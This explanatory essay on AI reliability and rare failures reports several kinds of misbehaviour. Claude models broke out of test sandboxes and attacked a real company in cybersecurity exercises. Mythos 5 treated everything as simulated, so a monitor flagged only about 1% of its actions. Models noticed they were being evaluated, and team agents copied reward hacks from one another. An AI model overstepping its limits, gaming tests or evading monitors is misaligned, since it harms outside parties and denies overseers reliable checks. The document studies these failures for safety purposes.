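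Tests before release had missed the problem because no cybersecurity exercise had combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. More runs of the old tests would not have exposed it, just as more Ariane 4 launches would not have exposed the fault that destroyed Ariane 5. However, the exercises ran without the filters that protect Anthropic's released models, and those filters would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

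### Did later training remove the fault?

Anthropic also gave its models programming tasks that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of the closed-off environment they were working in. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to cross it, with the version number in brackets:

| Model family | Runs with an attempt, oldest version first |
| --- | --- |
| Opus | 56% (4.6), 48% (4.7), 35% (4.8), 15% (5) |
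| Sonnet | 70% (4.6), 26% (5) |
| Mythos | 59% (5), 0% (5.1) |

The rate fell with each new version in a family, but Mythos 5 made the attempt far more often than the earlier Opus 4.8.

The best evidence that general training can correct failures nobody has listed comes from a test of biased reasoning, which means arguing around a rule or an inconvenient fact. Anthropic scored models from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely, so most of the improvement must have come from training aimed at other things.

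An experiment supports this explanation. Researchers took a partly trained Mythos 5, which averaged 5.2, and continued its training with more exercises in good conduct, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Its average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of these exercises but left them out of the released model's training, because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy and employees found the version without them more usable. Its tests at the time showed only a small decline in behaviour, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

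It is less clear that the newer models would behave well outside a test. In the recreated cybersecurity exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test does not show what they would do on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed the evaluation. If models are getting better at recognising tests, their failure rate can fall in tests without falling in use.

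### Copies and safeguards that fail together

Copies of a model share the same tendencies, like the Waymo cars that drove into the same closed lane. In the Opus 4.7 incident, all four separate runs attacked the same real company. But copies do not always act alike, because chance affects what each one does. The research model that stopped its attack, for example, usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

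Safeguards can have the same weakness. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they all fail under the same conditions, the combined failure rate is still 10%. Even if only one situation in a hundred defeats all ten, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, however independent they are the rest of the time.

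Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of the conditions under which they might fail. Their conclusion is theoretical and not based on a count of failures, but the Mythos 5 incident provides an example. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

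### Agents that copy one another

Another new use is putting agents in teams, which can raise their failure rate without any change to the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

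One sentence could also have a large effect. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without that sentence and with an empty record.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Rejecting a bad change in ordinary software keeps it out of the program, but here the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it and learn a method that passed the test.

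Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating is not inevitable. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater on a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages do not predict how often real teams cheat. But they give makers reason to doubt that agents tested one at a time will behave the same way in teams.

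### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A model can look safe in a test because the test is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

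Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures before they happen. They do not just record whether each prompt in a test produces a harmful answer. They measure p, the chance that it would, which for a particular sentence they can read off from the model's own calculations. They then convert p into a score that is higher for riskier prompts:

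- score = −log(−log p)

The theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, then log S is roughly a × ψ + b, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the riskiest should have a score near the level that one prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives

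- forecast score for the riskiest of n prompts = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is a half:

| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test of 1,000 prompts |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 prompts |
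| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Testers who ran each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of forecasts, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and the method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

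The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. They also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve, so the method is weakest where a system is gaining new uses.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks some rare, risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the common kinds. For all eleven models they tried, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of an answer beginning with an offensive word on real prompts marked as toxic. The cybersecurity incidents seem to be an extreme case, because the tests contained no exercises of the relevant kind.

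Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, retraining cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 and made the worst failures less severe. But when they left out a safeguard, retraining improved the forecast partly by making the model worse. The highest chance that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They therefore recommend checking a retrained model with measurements that its training never used.

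### Learning from use

Heavy use exposes rare failures quickly. If each of a million daily requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, one will appear about once a day. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe, it agreed that the risk of the model's own misbehaviour contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

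METR wrote this in March. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. This happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate. Still, because incidents can go undiscovered for months, weeks without a known incident are weaker evidence than weeks in which none occurred.

AI can make such incidents easier to find. After discovering the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter selected and found nothing else as serious. At one minute per record, that review would have taken a person more than 75 working years. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed the January incident because it left out the relevant records. However, a Claude model may overlook the same things as the Claude models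 it is checking.

Makers can also limit harm by releasing a system in stages. Suppose an update to the calendar assistant deletes a user's calendar once in 100,000 requests. With 10 million requests a day, a full release would delete about 100 calendars daily. If the makers first released it to 1% of users, it would delete about one calendar a day, with a 95% chance of deleting at least one within three days.

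A fault a thousand times rarer would probably go unnoticed in a trial of any reasonable length. After full release it would delete a calendar about every ten days, and the makers could repair the damage and apologise. Staged release therefore works well when a failure is either frequent enough to appear early or mild enough to tolerate. Jones and colleagues suggest extending it to some rarer failures by tracking the highest-risk prompts during use, so that developers can estimate, before anything goes wrong, how long they can safely continue.

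### The argument about long tails

Some failures are too severe to tolerate even once. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the LessWrong post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they arise cannot remove most of the danger when it comes from rare events. He imagines a fire insurer that pays out about $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade and, in general, N million dollars every N^1.5 months. The insurer learns from each fire and prevents similar ones. After some decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but Wentworth says its expected loss is still infinite because the rarest fires were always the main source of that loss. Eliminating the smaller fires has also removed events that might have served as a warning.

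The numbers in the example imply a finite expected loss. Fires of around $5 million happen every 11 months and cost about $450,000 a month on average. Those of around $25 million cost $200,000 a month, and those of around $125 million cost about $90,000. The monthly cost falls by more than half with each fivefold increase in size, so the total is finite, and preventing the common fires removes much of it. For the expected loss to be infinite, losses of N million would have to occur at least once every N months. Some risks may follow such a pattern, but that has to be shown for each one. In the replies, other readers point out that an insurer's losses have an upper limit anyway.

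Wentworth accepts that most losses have a limit, but bases his argument on the number of rare problems. If a driverless car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in a new way, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong, though there are about 1.2 billion different groups of six. Fixing these problems one at a time would achieve almost nothing. If they cause 30% of failures, engineers could fix everything else and still have 30% of the original failure rate.

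One reply is that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. Experience with ordinary software supports this, since most of the failures that NIST's researchers classified needed only one or two conditions to trigger them. How much failure rates differ between faults matters more than how many faults there are. Repairing a thousand faults out of a billion equally rare ones makes no noticeable difference, but if their rates are as unequal as those of IBM's faults, repair keeps lowering the failure rate, although more and more slowly.

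Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects in the same discussion that large technology companies do build complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them. Wentworth replies that their products are still full of bugs, and that the companies would not survive if one bug in a hundred killed somebody. Shah then suggests asking whether repair can reach the threshold of reliability that each use requires. For some products, he says, this takes far more work than people expect, but it is not impossible. Wentworth agrees with this framing.

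Shah and Wentworth still differ about advanced AI. Shah expects AI systems to make foolish mistakes, some of which may cost lives, but he doubts that a mistake alone could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He argues that a system capable of deliberately causing one would have to handle unfamiliar situations well, so it should also handle rare cases. Wentworth answers that a system could understand the world extremely well and still pursue the wrong aims. The cybersecurity incidents give his answer some support, since the models were skilled enough to break into unfamiliar systems but did not stop when they should have. That is a much milder failure than the one he has in mind, and both men regard the outcome as uncertain.

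### When there is no second try

Repair depends on someone noticing a failure and surviving it. Wentworth cites Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, as a case where a failure left no time for repair. In August 2012 a software error sent unintended orders to the stock market. The firm stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth extends the point to AI. He thinks humanity probably survives if people can see problems and keep fixing them, so AI is most likely to kill people in situations where that process fails. This is a good reason for some researchers to concentrate on those situations, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are.

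In *Security Mindset*, a security specialist with more than 20 years' experience describes a client that received a report of the same website vulnerability every year, because its programmers kept blocking the latest example attack without correcting the underlying mistake. Programmers in general needed many examples before they understood how to fix that kind of vulnerability properly. The specialist expects AI developers to get fewer examples, because the first real failure of a very powerful system has a high chance of being fatal.

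The specialist's record gives more reason for hope than this conclusion does. After years of work, he found ways to make about 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible for a programmer to introduce. The remaining vulnerabilities, roughly 20%, are too many if one of them could be fatal, but this approach is much better than blocking attacks one by one.

Whether milder failures come before severe ones therefore matters. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots" and thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults behind them. It also says that making far more powerful future models behave well reliably is an unsolved problem, and it supports pacing the development of advanced AI so that safety research can keep up. The incidents are evidence that at least some dangerous tendencies appear before they can do irreparable harm, but weaker evidence that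 all of them will. Developers who correct the tendencies they can see may also get fewer warnings of the rest.

### Code that grows faster than its use

AI may also slow reliability growth in ordinary software. Some programmers worry that it will produce much more code without people using software much more. Each piece of code would then get less use, and its bugs would take longer to appear. Insurers use past reporting delays to estimate how much money to set aside for accidents that nobody has reported yet. A software company that estimated its undiscovered bugs in the same way could underestimate them, because its data would come from a time when people wrote less code and bugs appeared sooner.

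Suppose a team used to release code with 100 faults each year, and users found half of them within the first year. With AI, the team releases far more code, containing 300 faults, and each feature gets a quarter as much use. If the faults are about equally easy to trigger, users find only 16% of them in the first year and take four years to find half. The team receives 48 bug reports in the first year instead of 50 and may conclude that quality has held steady, although the code has three times as many faults.

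The 1/t model of mature software implies that rarely used code contributes as much to the failure rate as heavily used code. The failure rate is then roughly proportional to the amount of code divided by its total use. If the amount of code quadruples while total use only doubles, the failure rate doubles, even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do.

The worry assumes that use will grow more slowly than code, which could be wrong. AI agents run programs as well as write them, so use may grow just as fast. AI can also search code for bugs before anyone runs it, as it did in Firefox, or simulate users in tests. Simulated users are a weaker substitute for real ones if they try only what someone thought to ask for. Until a new feature has had as much use as older ones had at the same stage, a team can compare them more fairly by counting failures per hour of use than by counting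 bug reports per release.
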